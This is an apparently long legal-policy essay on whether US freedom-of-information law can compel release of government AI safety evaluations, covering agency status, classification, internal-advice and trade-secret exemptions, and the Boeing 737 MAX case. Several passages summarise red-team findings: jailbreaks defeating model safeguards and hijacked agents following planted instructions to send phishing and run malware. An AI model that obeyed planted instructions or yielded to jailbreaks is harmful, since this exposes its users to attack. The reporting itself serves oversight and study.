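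It is harder to tell which White House offices the act covers. The statute mentions the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices around the president, but the courts exclude his immediate staff and any unit that only advises and assists him. The usual test is whether the unit has substantial authority of its own. In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996), the D.C. Circuit applied a version of this test to the National Security Council, considering how closely the council worked with the president, what authority he had delegated to it and whether it had a self-contained structure. The court held by two votes to one that the council was not an agency under the act, although it had handled FOIA requests for years.

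An advisory body outside the White House can still be an agency under FOIA. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend policy on AI and defence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested its records, and the government argued that the commission was not an agency because it only gave advice. In *EPIC v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge Trevor McFadden ruled for EPIC because Congress had called the commission an independent establishment in the executive branch, and FOIA covers such establishments. He reasoned that the authority test applies to units close to the president. If Congress set up an AI testing commission in similar words, its files would probably be open to requests from the start.

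FOIA's reach is less certain for the officials whom the administration planned to move from Commerce to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which is subject to FOIA, but he also advises the president personally, and papers from that role are not. Cairncross's office was created by statute, but no appeals court seems to have decided whether it is an agency under FOIA. A requester would do best to ask Commerce for its own copies.

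The Supreme Court may soon make it harder to prove that a White House unit is an agency. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked for records of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the unit that Trump set up to cut federal spending. The government said that DOGE only advised the president. A judge let CREW question DOGE's administrator under oath and collect documents about what DOGE had done. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's objection (CBS News, *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE*). The government argues that CREW would get much of what it wants before any court had decided that FOIA applies. But without the testimony and documents, CREW would have little way to show that DOGE did more than advise. Anyone who asked for the files of a White House AI testing office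 would face the same difficulty.

### Is there an agency record?

An agency has to release only "agency records", a term the Supreme Court limited in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). University researchers had used federal grants to follow about 1,000 diabetes patients and reported that a common drug seemed to raise the risk of death from heart disease. The government relied on the study when it proposed new warnings for the drug. Doctors who doubted the findings asked for the raw data, which the researchers had kept. The Court held that the data were not agency records because no agency had obtained them, even though the government had a right to demand them.

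Congress later softened this for research that universities, hospitals and non-profit groups carry out with federal grants. If an agency uses their published findings to make a binding rule or order, it must obtain the data on request. The change does not cover commercial contractors or tests that officials merely take into account.

In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. Copies of court rulings in the Justice Department's files were agency records even though judges had written them, so what a developer sends to CAISI can be an agency record too. To judge control, the D.C. Circuit looks at whether the author meant to keep control of the document, whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely, how far officials read or relied on it, and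 whether they filed it in the agency's own system. A label does not decide whether a document is an agency record. In 2026, a judge rejected the boilerplate "congressional records" label on some agency emails, according to American Oversight's *Judge Rejects Boilerplate “Congressional Records” Label Used to Shield Agency Emails* (2026).

If CAISI's staff send prompts to a model on a developer's servers and save the answers on their own machines, the saved answers are agency records. If an official instead watches the results on the developer's screen without copying them, *Forsham* suggests that the official's notes are the only agency record. FOIA would not prevent an agency from choosing to work this way to keep results from the public.

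Whether FOIA covers results held by a private evaluator depends on the contract. The Act covers records that a contractor keeps for an agency "for the purposes of records management", which would include logs in rented cloud storage. It can also cover records from work done under an agency's close direction. In a 1996 case about a smoking survey, the D.C. Circuit treated a contractor's data tapes as agency records because the health department had closely supervised the work. If Scale AI built DualChem under similar supervision, the test's questions might be agency records, although an exemption could still protect them. If Scale built the test independently and shared only the scores, *Forsham* would probably apply. The testing agreement is worth requesting early because it may show who holds which records.

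The White House can also keep control of documents that an agency holds. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that the Secret Service's logs of visitors to the president's office were not agency records, because the White House had kept control of them. The government might make the same argument about an assessment that Commerce's testing centre wrote for the president's advisers.

### What an agency has to prove

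Once a document passes both tests, the agency can withhold any part of it only by showing that one of the nine exemptions applies. The agency must release the parts that are not exempt and normally show how much it removed and why. If two pages of a 40-page report describe a working attack, those pages do not justify withholding the other 38.

Since 2016 the agency has also had to meet the foreseeable harm rule. The D.C. Circuit held in 2021 that general worries about discouraging frank discussion are not enough, and that officials must explain how releasing this kind of document in this setting would cause harm. For AI evaluations, the rule should help requesters more as time passes and developers fix the weaknesses a report describes, so an agency that takes two years to answer may weaken its own argument for withholding.

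FOIA has no general public interest test. Judges weigh the public interest when an agency withholds a document to protect someone's privacy, but not when it cites classification or trade secrets. *It's time for Congress to reform FOIA*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, asks Congress to add such a test to the other exemptions. It also notes that agencies withheld something in more than 81 per cent of the requests they decided on the merits in the year to September 2025. Most of those were partial releases, and outright denials came to about 6 per cent.

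### What agencies must post without a request

Agencies must publish some records online even if nobody requests them. These include final rulings in individual cases, policy statements that an agency has adopted but not printed in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette), and staff manuals that affect the public. An agency must also post any record it has released if three people have asked for it or if it expects more requests.

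If NIST released an evaluation of an American model to one newspaper, NIST would very likely have to post it for everyone, which partly answers the worry that a document obtained by one requester never reaches voters. A written rule saying which models count as "covered frontier models" might also be a policy statement that the NSA has to post, although the NSA could still withhold classified parts. An evaluation with no ruling attached is not on the list of records that agencies must post without a request, so they don't have to post most unpublished reports until someone has obtained them.

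The D.C. Circuit has held that a judge can order an agency to give such records to the person who sued, but not to post them for the public. The Ninth Circuit allows judges to order posting, which is another reason to sue in California.

### Whether anyone keeps the records and looks for them

A request can produce a record only if the agency kept one and its staff can find it. Nearly 30 per cent of the requests that agencies closed in the year to September 2025 ended with "no records". More than 600 of the information specialists who administer the Act have resigned or lost their jobs since Trump returned to office, according to *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?* (Shaw, 2026), a ProPublica article about bounced emails and broken request portals.

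Requesters are challenging the cuts in court. In April 2025 the health department closed the FOIA office of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and sent its work to headquarters. CREW sued, saying that its requests had gone unanswered for months. In spring 2026 Judge Timothy Kelly let the case continue on the theory that closing the office amounted to a policy of breaking the law, Law&Crime reported. He did not rule on the facts, and he had earlier refused to order the office to stay open. If NIST's backlog keeps growing, a group with several unanswered requests could try a similar claim.

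A request can fail if the file has already left the agency. Henry Kissinger gave the transcripts of his telephone calls as secretary of state to the Library of Congress, which is not an agency under FOIA. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that FOIA did not oblige the State Department to get them back, because they had left before anyone asked for them. The Court did not decide what would happen if an official moved a document to avoid a request. Requesting CAISI's older files early therefore reduces the risk that they will have been moved first.

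Files that reach the White House come under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official papers public property and requires staff to preserve them. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared the law unconstitutional, arguing that Congress had no power to pass it. Historians and watchdog groups sued. On 20 May Judge John Bates found the law "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House staff, including the National Security Council, to keep complying, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. The order does not bind Trump or Vice President JD Vance. It stayed in force while the government appealed, according to the case summary *American Historical Association v. Trump* (Dollard and Abufarha, 2026).

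The government told the appeals court that keeping so many records is a burden and could stop advisers from speaking candidly. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who criticises the law, still thinks Congress could probably pass a more "thoughtful" one, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). Foretek (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* that the judges pressed the government's lawyer hard on 16 October about where the president's power over his papers would end.

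If the Presidential Records Act remains in force, the public can generally start requesting the Trump White House's papers on AI testing in January 2034, five years after Trump's term ends. If it does not, he could take the papers with him or destroy them.

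## When national security and internal deliberation justify withholding

Much of an evaluation file consists of the government's own tests, logs, reports and emails. An agency that wants to withhold those records will usually rely on Exemption 1 (classified information), Exemption 3 (information that another statute keeps secret) or Exemption 5 (internal advice).

### What officials may classify

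Exemption 1 applies only to records properly classified under an executive order. In August 2026, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification, confirmed that Executive Order 13526 still sets the rules (*Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, 2026). The order, which President Obama signed in December 2009, allows officials to classify information only if four conditions hold (Information Security Oversight Office, *Executive Order 13526*, 2009).

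1. An official with classification authority makes the decision.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, or produced it or had someone produce it.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories.
4. The official reasonably expects that unauthorised disclosure would damage national security, and can describe the damage.

Most tests of dangerous capabilities would easily fit a classification category. One covers the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" and infrastructure that relate to national security, which would include the log of a model breaking into a simulated power company. Others cover weapons of mass destruction, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. Information from foreign governments has its own category, and officials must presume that leaking it would damage national security. They could therefore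 easily classify results that UK AISI shared in confidence.

A score on high school mathematics problems, which CAISI includes in its published reports, fits none of the order's classification categories well. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. A requester could cite that rule to obtain general research on how to measure models, but it would help little with a test of hacking skill, which is run for national security reasons.

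The ownership condition keeps developers' own work out of the classification system. If OpenAI tests its own model, the results belong to OpenAI. Sending CAISI a copy does not put them under government control, because the order defines "control" as the power of the agency that originated information to regulate access to it. The NSA could still classify its own analysis of those results. Nuclear weapon designs are an exception, since the Atomic Energy Act makes them secret no matter who wrote them.

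Once officials have built the "classified benchmarking process" that Trump ordered in June 2026, they can classify documents without deciding on each one separately. If a senior official approves a guide that lists benchmark scores as Secret, for example, every analyst who writes down a score must mark it Secret, even analysts with no classification authority of their own.

Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare anyone embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If CAISI's logs showed that a badly configured test had produced the finding behind a ban, officials could not classify the logs to hide the mistake. But a requester could rarely prove that this was the motive, and the same logs might also contain working attack code, which could be a legitimate reason for secrecy.

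An agency can classify a record even after someone has requested it, if a senior official orders this document by document. It can also classify a collection of individually harmless items if together they reveal something that meets the classification standard. NIST might use that rule to withhold a table of scores from its 40-odd evaluations, arguing that the pattern shows which skills worry the government.

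Other parts of the order help requesters. Officials must mark which paragraphs of a document are classified, and they should put the secret part in a separate annex whenever practicable if it is small. A well-prepared evaluation report would therefore reach the FOIA office already divided into classified and unclassified parts. Officials must also declassify information as soon as it stops meeting the standard for classification. But classification lasts ten years by default and can last 25, while a weakness in a model may matter for only a few months if the developer fixes it.

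### How closely judges check

In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court held that judges could not question whether officials had classified a document properly. Patsy Mink and 32 other members of Congress had sued for documents that officials wrote for President Nixon about an underground nuclear test in Alaska. Congress amended FOIA in 1974, over President Ford's veto, so that judges can read classified records in private and decide whether officials classified them properly.

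In national security cases, US courts generally accept an official's sworn statement that disclosure would cause harm if the explanation is logical or plausible. In 2012 a judge ordered the US Trade Representative to release a paper on the American position in trade talks that had collapsed years earlier, because he found the predicted harm implausible. The D.C. Circuit reversed him in 2013. A court would probably let the government withhold a benchmark score if an NSA official swore that releasing it would reveal which attacks the government can detect.

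The agency still has to describe what it is withholding. A privacy group asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for records about intelligence agencies' purchases of Americans' private data. In September 2025 Judge Christopher Cooper upheld redactions where the Vaughn index and a sworn statement explained what kind of method the passage would reveal. He refused to approve others because the office had offered "little more than boilerplate language", according to the Justice Department's summary of the ruling, *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025). Under that approach, an agency could not withhold part of an AI evaluation just by stating that "this transcript reveals intelligence methods", but "this passage records a working attack on widely used software" would very likely be enough.

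The group also argued that the government had already published the information. Cooper found that a general policy paper on purchased data did not match the passages the agencies had properly withheld. By the same reasoning, CAISI's published scores for an American model would not oblige the NSA to release its own scores for that model.

Anyone who wants a classified record can ask the agency to review it for declassification instead of going to court. Final appeals go to a panel of senior officials from several agencies, whose rulings bind the whole government unless the president overturns them. The Information Security Oversight Office reported that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of which had reached it because an agency missed a deadline. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New executive order gives DOGE more control of agency records*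 puts overclassification at 75 to 90 per cent. That is a campaign group's range for government secrets in general, and the rate for AI safety evaluations could be quite different.

### Records that another statute keeps secret

Exemption 3 covers information withheld under certain other statutes. A statute qualifies if it leaves officials no discretion to release the information, sets particular criteria for withholding, or names particular types of information to withhold. Statutes passed after October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3.

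The Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the statutes that courts have accepted as grounds for withholding records under that exemption. Some could apply to AI testing, such as a law covering technical data with military uses held by the Defense Department. NIST has a statute of this kind for its investigations of building failures, which lets it withhold information it received if its director finds that release might jeopardise public safety. CAISI has no equivalent statute for AI tests.

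The NSA has one of the broadest legal grounds for withholding information. Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959 protects information about the agency's functions and activities, even if it is unclassified. After a cyberattack on Google in 2010, the privacy group EPIC asked the NSA for records of its dealings with Google. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2012. Someone who asked the NSA which AI models it had tested could well get the same answer. Moving an evaluation from the Commerce Department to the NSA may therefore do more to keep it secret than classifying it would.

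The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is narrower. Congress wanted companies to tell the government and one another about attacks and software flaws, so it shielded them from lawsuits over what they shared. It also exempted the shared information from FOIA, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) notes. The bill text reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal requires officials to withhold it "without discretion". The Justice Department's list of July 2026 has no entry from the part of the U.S. Code that contains this law, so apparently no court has yet ruled on whether it qualifies.

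The law covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The U.S. Code (2020) defines the first term to include a description of a security vulnerability or a way of exploiting one. If a developer told the government that its model had found a flaw in a web browser, a FOIA request for that report would fail. But the law protects information that companies share, so it would not cover a transcript that CAISI saves after running a model itself.

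Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, are harder to classify. Congress wrote the definition for weaknesses that put a computer system or its data at risk, and getting a chatbot to explain how to make a poison doesn't involve breaking into it. An attack that hijacks an AI agent and makes it send out its user's passwords fits the definition much better.

The 2015 law is also temporary and now expires on 11 December 2026. It lapsed in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026 before a stopgap funding measure extended it in September, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the lack of a long renewal to Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who wants it to include a free speech provision.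 The House put an extension through 2035 in its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations asked negotiators on 1 November to keep it there, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). But by early December some lawmakers feared that Congress would fail to pass a defence bill for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

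If the law lapsed, information the government obtained while it was in force would stay protected from disclosure. Information that companies shared during a gap would need another exemption, unless Congress made the renewal retroactive. Trump's June order on AI led to Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws. Industry groups told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections.

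### Drafts, advice and final decisions

Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that a private party could not obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. It therefore brings ordinary litigation privileges, including attorney-client privilege, into FOIA. Agencies most often use the deliberative process privilege, which protects records that officials wrote before a decision and that form part of the discussion leading to it. The theory is that staff give franker advice when they do not expect it to become public. This privilege expires after 25 years.

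An email arguing that CAISI should raise a threshold is clearly deliberative. Transcripts and scores are facts, and the Supreme Court held in the same *Mink* case that agencies must normally release facts they can separate from advice. Judges make an exception when the choice of facts would reveal the discussion, for example in a summary that staff prepared to help a minister decide. That exception could cover a two-page briefing on a model's worst results, but not the full results behind it.

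The privilege also does not protect the reasoning behind an agency's final decision. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), Sears asked for memos in which lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board told regional offices whether to bring a case against an employer or union. The Supreme Court ordered the release of memos that closed a case, because nobody could appeal those decisions and the lawyers' reasoning was therefore the agency's final position. It let the board withhold memos that started a case, because the board still had to decide those cases. The Court called the reasoning that an agency actually applies its "working law", which the public is entitled to see.

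The parallel with AI testing is fairly close. If the NSA's director determines that a model falls below the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and nothing more happens, the memo explaining that determination looks like the memos that closed a case. An analyst's earlier memo recommending that determination would stay protected, and either memo could be exempt on other grounds.

CAISI's final report is harder to classify in these terms, because it is CAISI's final position but only advice to whoever decides what to do about the model. Its status depends largely on how the decision-maker uses it. In 2005 a federal appeals court in New York ordered the Justice Department to release a legal memo because officials had repeatedly cited it in public to defend a new immigration policy. If Lutnick adopted the reasoning as well as the conclusion of the "diversion risks" evaluation, Commerce would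 have difficulty calling it confidential advice.

The Supreme Court gave agencies more protection for drafts in *Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was planning a rule on structures that can kill fish as they draw cooling water into power stations and factories. Two wildlife agencies had to give an expert opinion on whether the rule endangered protected species. In 2013, their staff drafted opinions concluding that it did, but their superiors neither approved the drafts nor sent them to the EPA. The EPA revised the rule, and in 2014 the wildlife agencies concluded that the new version did not endanger those species. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, requested the drafts.

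The Court ruled against the group by seven votes to two. Justice Barrett wrote that a document is final if the agency treated it as its settled position, not just because nothing came after it. She added that an agency could not protect a real decision by labelling it a draft. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought that the draft often contained the real decision, because the other agency usually changed its plans before anyone issued a final finding of harm.

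His point applies strongly to AI. If testers find a dangerous weakness and the developer fixes it before release, the final report may describe a safe model, and only the draft will record the danger. After *Sierra Club*, a requester will probably not get the testers' draft conclusions but can still request the scores that prompted the fix. Similarly, the censorship results that Khanna suspects CAISI dropped from its reports on Chinese models would be easier to obtain than the emails about leaving them out.

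Exemption 5 covers communications within and between agencies, so a draft may lose its protection when the government sends it to the developer. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to papers that Native American tribes had exchanged with the Interior Department, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a dispute over water. A developer arguing with CAISI about a finding is also pursuing its own interests, so its emails fall outside the exemption, however candid they are. To withhold them, the government would have to rely on protections for the company's confidential information instead. Courts have not settled how the rule applies to emails between CAISI and UK AISI.

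Agencies must also explain each claim of privilege. In the case about purchased data, Cooper rejected a claim for recommendations that followed a briefing to Congress, because the office had not shown whether anyone later adopted them or how much authority the people who wrote them had. He found the office's warning about "chilling candid conversations" too vague to show foreseeable harm, but he accepted a claim for legal advice. An agency that wants to protect emails about an evaluation should expect to name the decision they led up to.

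### Advice to the president

The presidential communications privilege, which also falls under Exemption 5, is stronger than the deliberative process privilege. It covers a whole document, including the facts in it, and continues after the decision. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit extended it to documents that the president's close advisers and their staff write, or request and receive, while preparing advice for him. In 2004 the court declined to extend it to pardon documents that never left the Justice Department.

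Whether the government can withhold an AI evaluation may depend on who asked for it. If Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asked Commerce to assess a model so that he could advise Trump, the government could try to withhold the entire report, including the scores. If CAISI tested the model in its normal work, sending Kratsios a copy should not make Commerce's own report privileged. Some of the centre's staff now report informally to the White House, so more evaluations may be requested to advise the president. Even for those evaluations, the privilege has limits. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified Obama directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely among agencies.

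### Sensitive records that nobody has classified

Test questions that CAISI wrote itself but never classified may be the hardest records to withhold. Agencies once protected material like this under Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps of explosives stored at a naval base. Exemption 5 is not much help either. In the 1996 smoking survey case, the D.C. Circuit found no established privilege that would let the health department withhold data until its researchers had published on them.

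A requester might therefore have a decent claim to an unclassified set of questions, unless a research agreement with a company bars release. CAISI could respond by classifying the questions, which it could easily justify for those about chemical weapons but not for those about ordinary programming.

Exemption 7(F) covers records compiled for law enforcement if their release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. The agency does not have to name the person at risk. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit let the Department of Homeland Security use the exemption to withhold its protocol for shutting down mobile phone networks in an emergency. CAISI has no enforcement role, so its files would not ordinarily qualify. They might qualify if the FBI or Commerce's export-control bureau collected them for an investigation, but even then the exemption would apply much more readily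 to instructions for a weapon than to a table of scores.

### What CAISI has already released

Agencies usually claim that publishing an evaluation would help attackers or spoil the tests. CAISI's own reports are the best evidence on both points.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on nine sets of problems in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to the tests beforehand, so it could not select them based on the results. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the gap at about eight months. On 285 difficult hacking challenges, the model solved an estimated 32 per cent, against 71 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's model was also cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a comparable American model, on five of seven tests.

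CAISI published those results without publishing all of its questions. For one test, PortBench, which measures how well a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, CAISI described the task and gave the scores but withheld the problems.

The scores give some support to the claim that exposure spoils tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79. On the private PortBench, they scored 44 and 60. The gap would widen in this way if DeepSeek's model had trained on public problems, although the model may simply be worse at the kind of work PortBench requires. The risk of spoiling a test is a good reason to withhold questions that are still in use, but not to withhold scores or questions from tests that CAISI has retired.

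The first DeepSeek report, from September 2025, contained more about weaknesses. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST reported that the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow planted instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

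An attacker who read these figures would learn that the models were easy to misuse, but not which prompts to use. They were more useful to businesses deciding whether to build on DeepSeek. CAISI has also published this kind of figure for American models. Its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 gave scores for writing attacks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Anthropic's Mythos Preview got 57 per cent, GPT-5.5 got 41 and GLM-5.2 got 21. As in the Kimi K3 test, the American models ran with some of their safeguards switched off. After publishing those figures, Commerce would struggle to argue that a similar score for another American model on the market was too dangerous to release.

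### Why an unreleased American model is different

Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and anyone with some skill can strip out their safeguards. Hostile governments could have run tests like CAISI's, so attackers could learn little from its reports on these models that they could not find out for themselves. But when CAISI tests an unreleased American model, the government may be the only outsider that knows what the model can do. A foreign intelligence service could then learn from a published score that an American company had reached a new capability, and roughly when.

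Safeguards matter more for models that a company keeps on its own servers, because the company can repair a safeguard that testers got past. Nobody can repair the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The possibility of repair is a reason to delay publication until the safeguard is fixed, but not to keep the findings secret permanently. Anthropic took that approach in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which describes in general terms the weaknesses that government testers found in its safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI gave few details of its own and referred readers to posts by Anthropic and OpenAI (CAISI, 2025).

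The American and British institutes have already published after a delay. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the company their findings before the model's release on 22 October 2024, then published on 19 November, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes their methods in detail, including the instructions they gave to the model that graded answers. It also reports that American testers used jailbreaks that were already public to get past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. For biology, the institutes published only the American results.

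The Sonnet report shows that officials can publish an evaluation of an American model once it is on sale, but the models of 2024 were far less capable than today's. A detailed account of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hacking performance would have helped an attacker less than the same account of Mythos Preview would today. The published reports are also not a representative sample, because officials chose which ones to release. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Lutnick used it to declare that "American AI dominates". A Vaughn index would help to show whether the unpublished evaluations are more dangerous to release or merely less welcome to the administration or the developers.

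## When a company's confidentiality justifies withholding

Exemption 4 of FOIA lets an agency withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that it gets from an outsider and that is privileged or confidential. An agency would rely on this exemption for almost anything a developer handed over, and might try to stretch it to cover scores that its own staff produced.

A trade secret qualifies for Exemption 4 without further proof. Courts use two definitions, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*. The broader one covers most secret information that gives a business an advantage. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit adopted a narrower one, limited to secret, commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices for making things to sell. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, would probably qualify under either. But a developer can let officials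 test a model without handing over its weights, so most disputes would concern other information. For that information, the agency has to show that it is commercial or financial, came from a person outside the federal government, and is confidential.

Most of the information a developer supplies is commercial, but a 2023 D.C. Circuit decision limits what counts. The case concerned records about the government's supply of pentobarbital, a drug used in executions. The government argued that publicity would drive its suppliers away. The court held that information must be commercial in itself, and that the commercial consequences of releasing it are not enough. A measurement of what a developer's product can do would very likely qualify, but an embarrassing email would not become commercial just because the developer predicts that customers will leave.

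### What counts as confidential

From 1974, courts treated a company's information as confidential only if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in future or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. The D.C. Circuit relaxed that test in 1992 for information that companies volunteer. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear utilities had set up an institute that collected candid accounts of mishaps at their plants. The institute gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not release them without the institute's consent. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked for them. By seven votes to four, the full court held that volunteered information is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The court kept the stricter test for information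 that companies have to supply.

The group had warned that officials and an industry could agree to call submissions voluntary just to keep them from the public. The majority replied that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that maximizes disclosure. That reasoning applies well to the AI testing scheme, since Trump chose a voluntary framework and disclaimed a compulsory one.

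The Supreme Court went further in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had requested the amount each grocery shop in the country received in food stamps, a form of federal food aid. The lower courts ordered release because any harm to the shops would not be "substantial", as FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) recounts. Six justices rejected the requirement to show substantial harm, for which Justice Neil Gorsuch found no basis in 1960s dictionaries or early case law. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

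Gorsuch left open whether the government's assurance of privacy is essential, because the government had long given the grocers one. According to the Justice Department's digest of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, he did think the owner must keep the information private, since information that its owner shares freely can hardly be confidential. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had also dissented in the nuclear case, would have required genuine harm to the owner's business as well. He objected that FOIA should not cease to apply whenever government and business both want secrecy.

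The open question matters little for CAISI's planned tests, because developers can ask for a promise of confidentiality before testing starts. It matters more for documents that companies submit without an agreement. The American company that reportedly warned officials in June 2026 about a way around Anthropic's safeguards may have done so without such a promise. The company would not necessarily lose protection, because Justice Department guidance from 2019 tells agencies to consider implied promises as well as express ones.

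### Why volunteers get more protection

Since 2019 the legal test has been nearly the same for volunteered and compelled information. Developers that volunteer information now have an advantage mainly because they can bargain. They can withhold a model until officials promise secrecy, and Trump's order allows for "nondisclosure requirements". A developer legally required to submit its model lacks that leverage. If Congress ordered the testing and stated in the same law that the agency would publish the results, a company that then submitted its model could hardly claim to expect privacy. Congress would still have to respect the constitutional limits on taking trade secrets.

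Requiring companies to submit information does not by itself make that information public. Drug companies must submit their trial data to win approval, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) promises in its regulations to protect much of it from disclosure. If Congress required AI testing without addressing publication, requesters might gain very little.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The closest parallel to a request for an AI evaluation is a request for the government's safety review of the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018 one of these planes crashed minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. According to Judge David Tatel's opinion in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), Boeing had put larger engines on an old design, which made the plane prone to stall in some manoeuvres,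 and had written software called MCAS to counter this. One faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS could activate only in an unusual high-speed turn, so pilots needed no special training. A Boeing employee knew that MCAS also activated at ordinary speeds, and the company later admitted the deception.

The FAA grounded the plane, reviewed it for 20 months, and let it fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed the software, the manuals and the training. During the review FlyersRights, a passengers' group, asked for the documents the FAA was relying on. The FAA found more than 100, released some, and withheld or redacted most as Boeing's confidential information. The group had unusually strong facts, since the crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing had misled the FAA, and the FAA was now asking passengers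 to trust its second review. The group still lost in the trial court in 2021 and on every point in the D.C. Circuit.

FlyersRights argued that Boeing could not have expected secrecy, because the FAA's head had told Congress that transparency was a key to restoring trust and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". The FAA conceded that a company loses protection if it submits information when it knows, or should know, that the agency will publish it. Tatel held that general talk of openness fell far short of that, especially since FAA policy forbade releasing such data without the manufacturer's written permission. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, CAISI's director says that its agreements help it work "in the public interest", but that remark would help a requester just as little.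 A clause in the testing agreement allowing CAISI to publish its findings would help far more.

The group also argued that Boeing's methods of proving that the plane met the regulations had become part of the FAA's law, and that an agency may not keep its law secret. Tatel answered that Boeing had devised the methods for this plane alone and that they bound nobody else. A claim that a developer's private argument for its model's safety had become law would fail for the same reason. The threshold that the NSA applies to every developer's model looks much more like law, but Tatel noted that no court had yet used the rule against secret law to limit Exemption 4.

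The group also could not get more of the documents in redacted form. Judges presume that an agency has released what it can unless the requester offers some evidence to the contrary. The FAA swore that separating out more text for release would yield only meaningless sentence fragments. A Boeing paralegal swore that even the tables of contents would show competitors how the company wins certification. The FAA's position was stronger because it had rejected some of Boeing's objections and released the material in question.

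FlyersRights planned to appeal to the Supreme Court, Fierce Electronics reported, but Tatel's ruling still binds federal judges in Washington. It is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants a developer's submissions, but less of one for the rest of an evaluation file, because CAISI writes or chooses its own tests and runs them. In the FlyersRights case, Boeing did most of the engineering and the FAA checked it, so the withheld papers consisted almost entirely of Boeing's data. The FAA also published a summary of its 737 MAX review, which CAISI has not done for most of the American models it has tested.

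### Who made the score?

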